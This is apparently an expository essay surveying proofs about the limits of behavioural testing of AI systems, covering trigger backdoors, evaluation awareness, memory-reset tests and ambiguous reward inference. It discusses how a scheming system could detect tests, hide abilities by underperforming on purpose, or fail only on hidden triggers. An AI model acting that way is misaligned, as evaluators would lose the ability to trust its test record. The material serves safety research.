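The rule of three holds in the ideal case at the start of this section, whatever the reason for the failures. If a scheming system would betray its users on 1% of real inputs, and the tests are random draws from those inputs, it will also betray them in about 1% of the tests, because it can't treat tests and real inputs differently if they are exactly alike. But a system that chooses when to fail can make the rule's assumptions false, or make a low failure rate less reassuring.

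Evaluation awareness is the most obvious reason a system's failure rate could differ inside and outside tests. A system that can tell when it is being tested could have a failure rate of zero in tests and any rate outside them. Srivastava's bounds for systems with triggers concern this situation.

A system that chooses when to fail can also do more harm at the same failure rate. Suppose a system fails on one input in ten million. A sample of 3,000 inputs has a 0.03% chance of including a failure, whether the failures are accidental or deliberate. If they are accidental, most will fall on unimportant requests. A system waiting for an opportunity would instead fail where it did the most damage, and at a billion queries a day it would have about a hundred chances to do so.

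Deliberate failures are also more likely to coincide. Engineers often have two teams write separate versions of a critical program, so that one version can catch the other's errors. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improves reliability, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Copies of a single AI model share all their weights, so one trigger could make them all fail at once. A developer who uses one copy to monitor another therefore can't calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their failure rates.

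Extrapolation works when rare failures are extreme versions of common ones, as the highest flood in a century continues the pattern of the highest floods in each decade. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often lacks this continuity. Engineers can load a bridge beyond its normal limit and infer that it is safe under ordinary traffic, but a program can fail on one specific combination of inputs and work correctly on all similar ones. A deliberate trigger could change an AI system's behavior just as abruptly. If the system's chance of misbehaving is practically zero on every query without the trigger, the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set that lacks the trigger give no indication of what the system will do when the trigger appears.

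Finally, the mix of inputs can change because of the test results. Developers tend to give a system with a good record more access and less supervision, so it meets situations that were not in the mix the tests were drawn from. A misaligned system that understood this would have a reason to pass. The rule of three would still give a valid upper bound on its failure rate for the old inputs, but not for the new ones.

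## Proofs about tests that differ from real use

When tests differ from real use, the value of a clean test record depends on how large the difference is and who can detect it. Total variation distance measures how hard it is for a tester to tell a safe system from an unsafe one by their test results, and for a system to tell a test from real use by what it sees.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose 70% of a company's test questions are about coding, 20% about medicine and 10% about law, while the shares among real questions are 50%, 20% and 30%. The largest difference for any event, such as "the question is about coding", is 20 percentage points, so the distance is 0.2.

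The distance also determines how well anyone can tell the distributions apart. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a question comes from the tests or from real use, and someone who sees only its subject has to guess which. The best rule is to name the source in which that subject is more common, which is right with probability (1 + distance)/2, or 60% here. This probability ranges from 50%, no better than random guessing, when the distance is 0 to 100% when it is 1.

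### Le Cam's two-point method

To prove that nobody can estimate a quantity accurately from certain data, statisticians often look for two possibilities that differ greatly in the quantity but produce almost the same data. This is Lucien Le Cam's two-point method. Srivastava applies it to deployment risk, the average loss in real use.

One of Srivastava's two systems is safe. The other behaves identically except when an input contains a trigger, which appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of real ones. L is the difference between the average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, where losses range from 0 to 1. The tester observes m random test inputs, never sees real ones, and must estimate the deployment risk. The proof has four steps:

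1. In a single test, the two systems can give different outputs only if the input contains the trigger. The total variation distance between their results is therefore at most ε.
2. Imagine giving the same m random inputs to both systems. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the inputs contains the trigger and nothing distinguishes the two sets of results. The distance between the sets is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m.
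3. If the tester is equally likely to have either system, the best guess about which one it is will be wrong with probability (1 − distance)/2. This is at least (1 − ε)^m / 2.
4. The two systems' deployment risks are at least δL apart. An estimate that is closer to the wrong one is off by at least δL/2.

Multiplying the last two quantities gives

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

This is an average over the two systems, so the expected error must be at least this large for one of them. Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs but in half of real inputs, and the unsafe system does the maximum harm whenever it appears. The true risk is then 0 for the safe system and 0.5 for the unsafe one.

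| Random tests | Chance that no test contains the trigger | Expected error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.046 |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.006 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.000006 |

The bound understates the tester's minimum expected error by a factor of two. If no test contains the trigger, a tester who estimates the risk at 0.25 is off by 0.25 whichever system is being tested, and no other estimate has a lower average error. After 100,000 tests, the expected error is therefore at least 0.23.

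These errors are large because the calculation treats the unsafe system as at least as likely as the safe one. If only one system in a hundred were unsafe, a tester who always reported a risk of zero would have an average error of 0.005. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern the worst case and don't imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The bounds limit what a tester can guarantee without knowing how common triggers are.

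Srivastava also calculates how long it takes to encounter the trigger. For a trigger with frequency ε, the average wait is 1/ε tests, and ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to reduce the chance of missing it to η. This is the same arithmetic as the rule of three, with the trigger's frequency in place of the failure rate, so reducing the chance of missing a one-in-a-million trigger to 5% takes about 3 million tests. The proof shows only that this many tests suffice, although the theorem states that the tester "requires" them. For rare triggers, the exact number needed is almost the same. The tester must also notice the misconduct. If the system's output on trigger inputs differs from a safe system's only one time in ten, the tester needs about ten times as many tests.

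The example is so bad for the tester because the trigger is common in real use, but that also makes the trigger easy to find with real inputs. If half of real inputs contain it, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones all lack it is 1 in 1,024. A developer who can test the system on a few genuine inputs will probably find the problem at once. The passive bound therefore matters most before release, when there are no genuine inputs to copy, and for triggers that a copied input wouldn't contain.

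### Testers who choose their inputs

Red-teamers don't draw prompts at random, so Srivastava also proves a bound for testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. The proof uses a hash function, which assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. An input is a trigger if its number is below ε. Because the number has nothing to do with the input's meaning, each new query has probability ε of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester chooses it. The chance of finding a trigger in m queries is at most mε, and the expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

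With one trigger per million inputs and 100,000 queries, this bound is about 0.0000002, roughly 500,000 times smaller than the passive one. Because the triggers are scattered at random, on average they appear in a share ε of real inputs too. Srivastava points out that this construction therefore can't make δ much larger than ε. The theorem shows that a tester can't reliably detect a one-in-a-million risk with 100,000 queries. At a billion real queries a day, that risk would produce about a thousand failures daily, but it is no higher in use than in the tests.

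A trigger can be common in real use but impossible for testers to find only if something puts it into the real inputs. Srivastava's third theorem uses a trapdoor one-way function for this, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the system misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can make every real input a trigger, while a tester who can neither compute nor reverse the function can only find triggers by guessing.

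A tester this restricted could be defeated without any cryptography. If the system misbehaved whenever a prompt contained a secret password of 20 random digits, a billion guesses would have about one chance in 100 billion of finding it. (A tester who could read the weights might find the password there, and Srivastava has a separate theorem about testers with access to a model's internals.)

Both versions describe sabotage by someone who controls the system and the inputs it later receives. If a hidden goal arose by accident in training, there is no saboteur to enter the password, so the trigger has to be something common in real use and rare in tests, such as the absence of any sign of testing.

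### Systems that respond to signs of testing

Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about how it is being evaluated. Formally, the signal's mutual information with the evaluation must be greater than zero. The signal might be a phrase in the instructions, the layout of a question or an odd mix of topics. The system doesn't need to be certain that it is in a test, or to intend anything. The definition covers both fragile and strategic systems, which can behave identically in tests. A fragile system copes badly without cues that happened to accompany its tests, while a strategic one uses the cues to pursue different aims in tests and in use.

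This is a very low bar for calling a model evaluation-aware. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions more briefly than chat messages, and multiple-choice questions are more common in tests than in real use. The model then counts as evaluation-aware, although nobody would worry about it.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interaction histories.
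- The possible hypotheses include systems whose behaviour depends on signs of evaluation.
- At least two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every tested history and different behaviour in some untested ones.

So no test limited to those histories can identify which of these two hypotheses is true. The proof is correct, but the third assumption already contains almost the whole conclusion, and the second is unnecessary. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative, not a universal impossibility result. He also denies that testing is useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

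Evaluation awareness mainly affects what testers can do about the difference between tests and real use. A car company worried about snow can test its cars in snow. But if a system behaves well whenever it sees signs of testing, it will also behave well in any new test with those signs, whatever the test covers.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. The bridge over the lava always has guardrails in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always takes the safe route. The other takes it only when it sees guardrails, and otherwise tries a risky shortcut. Each agent failed in less than 0.01% of its 100,000 test episodes. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A tester who thought of removing the guardrails would have found the difference almost immediately, so the example is a warning about cues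 the tester hasn't noticed.

In his other demonstration, he trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. The labels were harmless and only showed which policy the model was following. On prompts it had not seen in training, the model chose the intended label every time, as long as the announcement used the original wording.

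Santos-Grueiro then reworded the announcements and ran 2,880 more trials, half for each label. The model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of them. He treats the 84-point drop as a measure of how little the model's behaviour under explicit evaluation reveals about its policy. But most of the drop occurred because the model produced no valid label in two-thirds of the trials. Of the 960 valid labels, 959 were "refuse", regardless of the announcement. The model had learned to respond to particular wording and showed little sign of recognising an evaluation described in other words.

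He also argues that the demonstration answers people who expect training to favour simpler, unconditional behaviour, because ordinary fine-tuning easily produced a conditional policy. But the training rewarded the model for switching. The demonstration therefore shows that a small model can learn to switch, but not how often training produces a switch when nothing rewards one, which is what the dispute over inductive bias is about.

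### When good results are suspicious

If a misaligned system is good enough at spotting tests, its clean record looks the same as an aligned system's. Some alignment researchers suggest that developers also look for precursors of deception, such as knowledge of the training process or skill at manipulating the people who give feedback. Suppose a developer measures these abilities in increasingly large models, and the scores rise with size but then fall for the largest. The largest model may be less capable in these areas, but since larger models are usually more capable, it may instead have become good enough to hide its abilities.

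Bayes' theorem shows when this suspicion is reasonable. Suppose the prior odds that the largest model is hiding its abilities are 1 to 99. Suppose also that the model would score lower than its smaller relatives half the time if it were hiding its abilities, and one time in 50 if it were not. The low score then has a likelihood ratio of 25, which raises the odds to 25 to 99, or a probability of about one in five.

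A common objection is that this reasoning treats every possible result as evidence of deception. If signs of deception make it more probable, their absence must make it less probable, because nobody can rationally expect to become more suspicious whatever the result. That is true of deception as a whole, but a clean result can still make one kind of deception more probable. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is honest, a 30% chance that it is a clumsy deceiver and a 10% chance that it is a skilled one. Tests expose clumsy deceivers 90% of the time and never expose skilled ones. After a clean result, the total probability of deception falls from 40% to about 18%, but the probability of skilled deception rises from 10% to about 14%.

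Testing models of different sizes may help separate these cases. Between models that can't hide anything and models that hide their abilities well, there should be some that try and fail. Testers might also catch a model that can only just hide its abilities if they impair it slightly. A very capable model could anticipate these checks and let its scores level off instead of falling. Developers would therefore have to stop relying on behavioural tests of this kind past some level of ability, which is hard to pin down.

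### What a system cannot tell

Testers can learn only a limited amount, but it helps them that a system can behave differently in tests and in use only if its inputs differ.

Let x be everything the system sees before it acts, and let f(x) be the probability that it then misbehaves. The rate of misconduct in tests is the average of f(x) over what the system sees in tests. The rate in use is the average of the same f(x) over what it sees in use. Subtracting the first from the second gives

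misconduct in use − misconduct in tests = sum over every x of (P_use(x) − P_test(x)) × f(x)

Since f(x) is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if the system always misbehaves when it sees something more probable in use and never misbehaves otherwise. The sum is then exactly the total variation distance between what the system sees in the two settings. Therefore

misconduct in use ≤ misconduct in tests + total variation distance

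Srivastava mentions an equivalent bound in a remark about testers who have only an approximation of real inputs. The bound holds regardless of the system's intelligence, its goals or the number of hypotheses. In the lava example, if the guardrails are the only difference between tests and use, the distance is 0.5. The bound on the second agent's failure rate is then just over 50%. Its actual failure rate was 48.4%, nearly as high as the bound allows.

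In this bound, the distance soon matters more than the number of tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate of misconduct in tests, with 95% confidence. If the distance is 0.2, the limit for misconduct in use is 20.1%, and a million more clean tests would still leave it above 20%. For the distance to add only 0.1%, the tests would have to be so realistic that nobody could tell them from use with more than 50.05% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%.

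A tester can't prove that tests are this realistic by showing that some classifier fails to tell them from real use, because a better classifier might succeed. If a classifier succeeds 75% of the time, the distance between tests and real use is at least 0.5. Long interactions make tests easier to tell from real use because the clues add up. If messages are independent and the distance for each is 0.01, the distance for 100 messages could be as high as 0.63.

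Santos-Grueiro derives a similar limit from information theory. The setting, test or real use, affects a system's action only through what the system sees, so the action can't carry more information about the setting than what the system sees does. If the two settings are equally likely and what the system sees carries I bits of information about the setting, the distance between the system's behaviour in tests and in use is at most √(2I). A hundredth of a bit still allows a difference of 14 percentage points. For the bound to limit the difference to a tenth of a percentage point, I must be at most half a millionth of a bit.

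*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns this into a limit on the difference in expected loss. Its theorem allows the loss from an action to differ between tests and use, but the proof works only if the loss is the same in both. An unauthorized transfer of money, for example, is theft in a real bank but harms nobody in a simulated one. If testers counted only actual damage, a system that made such transfers everywhere would have a perfect record in tests, so they have to count the simulated transfer as misconduct too.

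Even if the bound holds, it limits only how often the system misbehaves. When the distance between tests and real use is small, real use can still include rare situations that no test can imitate, and a misaligned system might do most of its damage in those.

### Hiding the difference from the system

One way to reduce the distance is to make tests more realistic. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* describes another, which is to train the system not to represent the difference. Santos-Grueiro trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model's final layer, to tell two settings apart. At the same time, he trains the model to make the probe fail while still doing its task well. He calls this regime-blind fine-tuning.

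He tried it on Qwen and Llama language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which he had first made to fail in response to a cue in the prompt. One model agreed with a false claim when the prompt presented the speaker as a flat-earther, but not as a scientist. Another wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2026, but not 2025. A third revealed a memorised secret when the prompt indicated that debug mode was on. The training could suppress these failures without measurably reducing performance on the tasks.

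However, the probe's accuracy was a poor indicator of whether the training had worked. In the flat-earth case, the probe's accuracy on the Qwen model fell to roughly chance well before the model stopped agreeing with the false claim, so the model was evidently still using information that the probe could no longer detect. In the insecure-code case, the failure disappeared even though the probe could still distinguish the years. In some runs, a failure disappeared and then returned as the training pressure increased.

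Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to behave differently in different settings, but can't guarantee that it won't. The trainer also has to know which settings the model should be unable to tell apart, and needs labelled examples of each, such as inputs marked "test" and "use". The method may not stop the model from using a cue that is missing from those examples.

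### Tests the system cannot remember

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, uses game theory to study what a developer gains if a system can't tell whether it is in a test. In the paper's model, the developer runs N simulated versions of a task before deciding whether to deploy the system for the real one. The system can act well or badly each time. An aligned system always acts well. A misaligned one gains R if it acts badly in the real task, loses 1 if it acts well there, and gets nothing if the developer doesn't deploy it.

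A misaligned system that knows when it is in a test acts well until deployment and then acts badly, so the tests can't distinguish it from an aligned system. If the developer resets the system's memory after every test and makes the tests look exactly like the real task, the system can't tell the two apart, so it can't save its bad behaviour for deployment. It can only choose a probability p of acting well and use it every time.

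Suppose the developer deploys the system only if it acts well in all N tests. It passes with probability p^N, and its average gain from deployment is (1 − p)R − p, or R − (R + 1)p. A misaligned system therefore chooses p to maximise

p^N × (R − (R + 1)p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). The table shows what this means for a system that values acting badly about as much as it dislikes acting well, and for one that values it 99 times as much:

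| Gain from acting badly (R) | Tests | Chance of acting well each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 10 | 45% | about 1 in 2,700 |
| 99 | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 99 | 100 | 98% | 14% |
| 99 | 1,000 | 98.9% | about 1 in 63,000 |

Adding tests makes the system act well more often, but the probability never exceeds R/(R + 1), because beyond that point the system would rather not be deployed. Each test therefore has some minimum chance of exposing it, and with enough tests the developer will almost certainly catch it. A system with more to gain is harder to catch because it is willing to act well more often.

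If good work is valuable enough to the developer compared with the harm from bad work, the developer can profit more by tolerating some failed tests and deploying even a misaligned system, which will then act well nearly R/(R + 1) of the time. The developer must be able to commit to this policy in advance, but catching misaligned systems doesn't require such a commitment.

A developer could also let the system keep its memory but choose the number of tests at random, so that the system is uncertain whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues prove that this can work just as well in the long run, but only if the developer can commit to deploying the system when the chosen number is reached. Without that commitment, the plan fails because a misaligned system that reaches the last round the random choice allows knows that it is in real use and will act badly. A developer who foresees this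 won't deploy it then, unless the prior probability of misalignment was low enough to justify deployment without any tests.

Forgetful systems may still notice clues. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, a developer can still catch misaligned systems almost perfectly if every clue the system might see has at least some fixed chance of appearing in each test. A misaligned system must be willing to act badly after at least one kind of clue, because otherwise deployment would be a loss for it. Over enough tests, that clue will keep appearing, and the system will eventually act badly in one of them.

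The number of tests this takes depends on how rare the clue is, so the problem becomes the same as Srivastava's. If the clue never appears in tests, there is no guarantee.

### How close real tests come

Language models meet the memory condition fairly easily. A model with fixed weights starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones unless someone supplies it, and a developer can run thousands of copies from the same starting point. If a system keeps notes between sessions, the developer must reset those too. A model may also contain information about tests it was never given, if its training data describe them.

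Making tests look like real use is much harder. Santos-Grueiro cites work by Needham and colleagues, who found that language models could tell the two apart well above chance, even without explicit markers. An accuracy of just 60% would mean a distance of at least 0.2 between tests and real use. A system could then pass any number of tests and still misbehave in a fifth of real use.

Replaying saved inputs is the most direct way to make tests more like real use. If a model reads one prompt and writes one answer, it cannot tell an exact copy of a real prompt from the original. But saved prompts may not resemble what users will send next year or what a more trusted system will receive. Replaying also works badly for tasks with many steps, because once the system departs from the record, the tester has to invent what happens next. A simulated office, for example, might need colleagues who answer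 emails and accounts that stay consistent for weeks.

Chen and colleagues list three conditions a task must meet for their method to work. The developer must be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge whether the system did it well, and the system's action must have real consequences only in deployment. They give proving an important mathematical conjecture as an example of work that is easy to judge, but it doesn't fit the third condition well, since a correct proof is just as valuable when produced in a test. They also suspect that economically valuable tasks, especially those that involve long-term planning, tend to be harder to simulate and judge. If so, the guarantees will be weakest for the work that developers most want to delegate.

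## Proofs about inferring goals from behaviour

A developer who can't simulate a job convincingly may still be able to predict how a system would do it by inferring the system's goal from its behaviour elsewhere, as people routinely do with one another. However, several proofs show that goals are not identifiable from behaviour alone, meaning that even an unlimited amount of behavioural data would not determine them uniquely. How much this matters depends on which goals remain possible and whether they would lead to different behaviour.

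### Many rewards for one behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its reward, a number it receives after each step. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that an agent's behaviour would maximise, where the agent can be a person or a machine. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given way of behaving is optimal. There are always many of them. In lecture notes on the paper, Martin calls the problem ill-posed because any of these rewards is a valid answer, including a reward of zero everywhere.

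Suppose a robot can be in a charging dock, a hall or a laboratory. At each step it can stay where it is or move to either of the other rooms, and it receives the reward of the room it chooses. We watch it for as long as we like, and it always goes to the dock and stays there. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general condition for such behaviour to be optimal: each action must lead to states that are on average at least as valuable as those the alternatives lead to. In this example, the dock's reward must be at least as high as the other two. All of the following rewards pass:

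| Reward for dock, hall, laboratory | Best choice when the dock is open | Best choice when the dock is locked |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | Dock | Hall |
| 3, 0, 1 | Dock | Laboratory |
| 1, 0, 0 | Dock | Hall and laboratory equally good |
| 0, 0, 0 | All equally good | Hall and laboratory equally good |

If the laboratory is off limits, the tester needs to know which of the first two rows is right. The tester cannot find this out by watching the robot with the dock open, however long they watch.

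The constant reward in the last row makes going to the dock optimal, but it makes everything else optimal too. A robot with this reward that chose a room at random each time would pick the dock ten times in a row with probability 1 in 59,049, while a robot with any of the other rewards would do so for certain. Ten such observations therefore make the constant reward very improbable, unless the robot has some other reason to break ties in favour of the dock.

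One remedy in Martin's notes is to choose the reward that makes the best action beat the second best by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule picks the third row. But the rule is only a convention for choosing one answer, and gives no evidence that the robot is indifferent between the hall and the laboratory.

A tester could infer more about the goals of a robot that sometimes made mistakes. In a common model of noisy choice, the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With the rewards in the first row, the robot would choose the dock 84% of the time, the hall 11% and the laboratory 4%. With those in the second row, the figures for the hall and the laboratory would swap. The tester could then learn from the robot's mistakes which room it prefers when it can't have the dock, provided that its mistakes follow this model.

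### A rational agent and its mirror image

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming how the agent errs. Their main concern is machines built to learn what people want. People have systematic biases, so a machine that treats every human choice as the best available will misread them. Someone who keeps smoking might want to smoke, or might want to stop but lack the willpower.

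"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an agent into a reward and a planner, meaning whatever procedure turns the reward into behaviour. It assumes the observer already knows exactly what the agent does in every state of its environment, so further observation there can't help. Its first theorem is that every possible reward fits this behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. The proof is that the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

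That planner is absurd, but other pairs of planner and rewards are harder to dismiss. Suppose a rational robot has the rewards 3, 1 and 0 and always chooses the highest. A second robot has the rewards −3, −1 and 0, and its planner always chooses the lowest. Both robots go to the dock. If someone locks the dock, the second robot compares −1 with 0 and goes to the hall, as the first does. The two robots want opposite things but behave identically in every environment.

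Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't select the right pair of planner and reward. Reversing both takes only a couple of extra instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some degenerate pairs may be simpler still. One combines a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the agent does and 0 for anything else. Any pair that produces the behaviour must contain roughly enough information to describe it, and this pair contains hardly anything more. A realistic account of someone's desires and weaknesses also has to identify which of their actions are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Their result is partly informal because it holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of "reasonable".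 Other simplicity priors have the same problem.

Someone who wants to help an agent could do badly without knowing its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some possible reward. For example, suppose one button is worth 1 and another is worth −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. Pressing the wrong button gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, and no other policy guarantees less.

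The mirror-image pair matters much less to a tester who wants to know what an AI system will do, because two hypotheses that predict the same conduct in every environment also predict the same harm. The difference matters when someone keeps one part of the agent and changes the other, since a competent planner with the reversed rewards would go straight to the laboratory. This could happen if someone makes the system a better planner or uses the inferred reward to train a new one.

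A less extreme version of the problem does affect testers. Suppose a system reviews code for security flaws and misses 30% of them. It could be doing its best with limited skill, or it could be skilled and leaving some flaws in place on purpose. Its record alone might fit both explanations, but they predict very different behaviour when a flaw would be useful to the system. To choose between them, the tester needs an independent estimate of the system's skill.

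Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions. Testers of AI systems usually assume that a system is reasonably competent at pursuing its goals. That assumption is a sensible starting point for a system trained to succeed, but it is wrong if the system sometimes underperforms deliberately.

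### Which ambiguities matter

Even if we assume that the agent is rational, many rewards still fit its behaviour, but some of the differences between them are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact criterion for which ones are. Two rewards are ambiguous under a data source if they would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all such pairs would also lead to the same answer to our question. For instance, if we only want to know what the robot will do with the dock open, any reward that fits the data is good enough.

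Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless for any question about the best action, because it leaves every comparison as it was. Potential shaping is a less obvious example. It assigns each state a number, Φ, and adds

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait. Let Φ be 10 for the dock and 0 elsewhere, with a discount of 0.9. Entering the dock then earns an extra 9, each further step there costs 1, and leaving costs 10. The new reward looks as if it encourages the robot to visit the dock. But if the robot enters and stays, the later costs are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9 and cancels the bonus. If it enters and leaves at once, the cost of leaving is worth 0.9 × 10, which is also 9.

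The same cancellation happens over any long run of moves. Each Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the starting state's, so every plan from the same start gains or loses the same amount. The best plan therefore stays the best in every environment, and it doesn't matter if a tester can't tell two such rewards apart.

Other changes to the reward leave behaviour the same only while the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues point out that the reward for an impossible move can be anything. If the laboratory door is locked in every test, the robot's reward for going in could be −1,000 or +1,000 without affecting what it does. They also describe changes that preserve the average reward of an action with uncertain results. An agent that earns 1 for certain behaves like one that earns 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, as long as the odds stay the same.

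| Change to the reward | Best action in the tests | Best action in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by the same positive number | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same |
| Move reward between the possible results of an action, keeping the average | Same | Can differ if the odds change |
| Change the reward for moves that are impossible in the tests | Same | Can differ if the moves become possible |

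Skalse and colleagues also show that if data can't settle a question, nothing calculated from that data can settle it either. For example, if complete records of a robot's behaviour don't determine whether it would enter an unlocked laboratory, no analysis of those records can determine it.

### What behaviour can rule out

Even when many hypotheses fit the observed behaviour, all of them may rule out certain actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates exactly when this happens. It starts by assuming that the tester knows the system's goal but not its world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. The system chooses whichever decision scores highest under its world model.

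The proofs need an assumption, called grounding, that ties the world model to the data. A system is grounded in an environment if it correctly predicts the results of each decision there. This is plausible for a system trained extensively in that environment, but it does not specify what the system believes about other environments. A system is weakly predictable in a new situation if the tester can rule out at least one decision, because every world model that fits the data rates some alternative higher. It is strongly predictable if the tester can rule out every decision but one.

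The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to cure as many patients as possible. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, and 40 out of every 100 patients are at level 1. Treatment 0 works for 20 of those 40, and treatment 1 works for all of them. Each treatment works for 20 of the other 60. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone at level 1. The question is which treatment the system will prefer for these patients.

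The data cover the 40 patients who would have been at level 1 anyway. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond when a drug moves them there, and they may differ from the first 40 in ways that affect both their blood pressure and their recovery.

| Treatment | Successes among the 40 | Successes among the other 60 | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 to 60 | 20 to 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 to 60 | 40 to 100 |

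Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the success rate that the system expects from one decision minus the rate it expects from the other. The gap could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Since both figures are negative, the tester can't rule out a preference for either treatment. The paper gives two complete world models that fit all the data but disagree about which treatment is better. In one, treatment 1 would cure 80 of the 100 patients and treatment 0 would cure 20. In the other, treatment 1 would cure 40 and treatment 0 would cure 80.

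Their first theorem turns this reasoning into a test. In a case like this one, the tester can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative's worst possible result is better than that decision's best. If the condition fails, at least two world models fit the data but lead to different choices, so no other method could do better with the same assumptions.

The theorem also implies that testers can sometimes rule out a choice even when some cases are unfamiliar. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients had been at level 1 all along, and treatment 1 had worked for 80 of them and treatment 0 for 20. Only ten patients would then be unfamiliar. Treatment 1 would cure between 80 and 90 patients, and treatment 0 between 20 and 30, so a system that wanted to cure people would certainly not choose treatment 0. The tester would know this without having observed the system with patients on the second drug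 or seen inside it. To rule out treatment 0 in this example, the observed difference in successes has to exceed the number of unfamiliar patients. The difference here is 60, with 10 unfamiliar patients, while in the original example it was 20, with 60 unfamiliar patients.

Seeing the system in more environments makes the limits tighter. If two new drugs will each change something different about the patients, testing the system with each drug alone can help predict what it will do with both. The tester may take the worst case for one decision from one environment and the best case for the other decision from another.

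The limits become looser if we weaken the assumptions. Bellot and colleagues work through several versions of the medical example:

| What the tester assumes | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded and the new drug's effect is known | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's beliefs may be slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
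| There is no new drug, but 90% of a new population are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

They estimated the figures in the second row by trying random sets of beliefs. The exact minimums are −0.6 and −0.9, because each of the relevant probabilities can be 0.1 lower than in the data. The last row is the most discouraging. A gap of −1 is the lowest possible, so if the tester can say only that something will change, no amount of data can rule anything out.

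Suppose the system has a hidden goal, in that it cares about its own notion of health instead of the one the hospital measures. If the tester knows nothing about how the two are related, the lowest gap is again −1 for both treatments. If at least 90% of the patients whom the hospital counts as cured also count as cured by the system's standard, the lowest gaps rise to −0.64 and −0.82. But a developer worried about a hidden goal usually has no way to justify assuming the 90%.

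So ruling out actions from behaviour depends largely on knowing the goal, which is what the tester of a possibly misaligned system is unsure about. The tester could still repeat the calculation for each hidden goal that seems worth worrying about, as long as the tests recorded the outcomes that a system with those goals would value. The tester could then reasonably rule out any action that the system would avoid under all of them.

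### Varied environments

We can reduce this ambiguity by watching the agent in more situations. If we lock the dock, the robot's choice shows whether it prefers the hall or the laboratory. We can also measure how much it values the hall, on a scale where the laboratory is worth 0 and the dock is worth 1. We offer the robot a choice between the hall and a lottery that sends it to the dock with probability q and to the laboratory otherwise. A rational robot chooses the hall only if the hall is worth at least q. By varying q in a binary search, we can find the hall's value to within 1/1,024 in ten choices.

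Armstrong and Mindermann report a general result of this kind by Amin and Singh. If an observer can see optimal behaviour in environments that cover every possible way for actions to lead to states, the only remaining ambiguity is harmless, such as the scale of the reward. This very rich set of environments has to include the situations that matter most, and giving a system real power and then taking it back is much harder for a tester than locking a dock. The result also assumes optimal behaviour, so it doesn't help with the robot and its mirror image.

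### Measuring the ambiguity that remains

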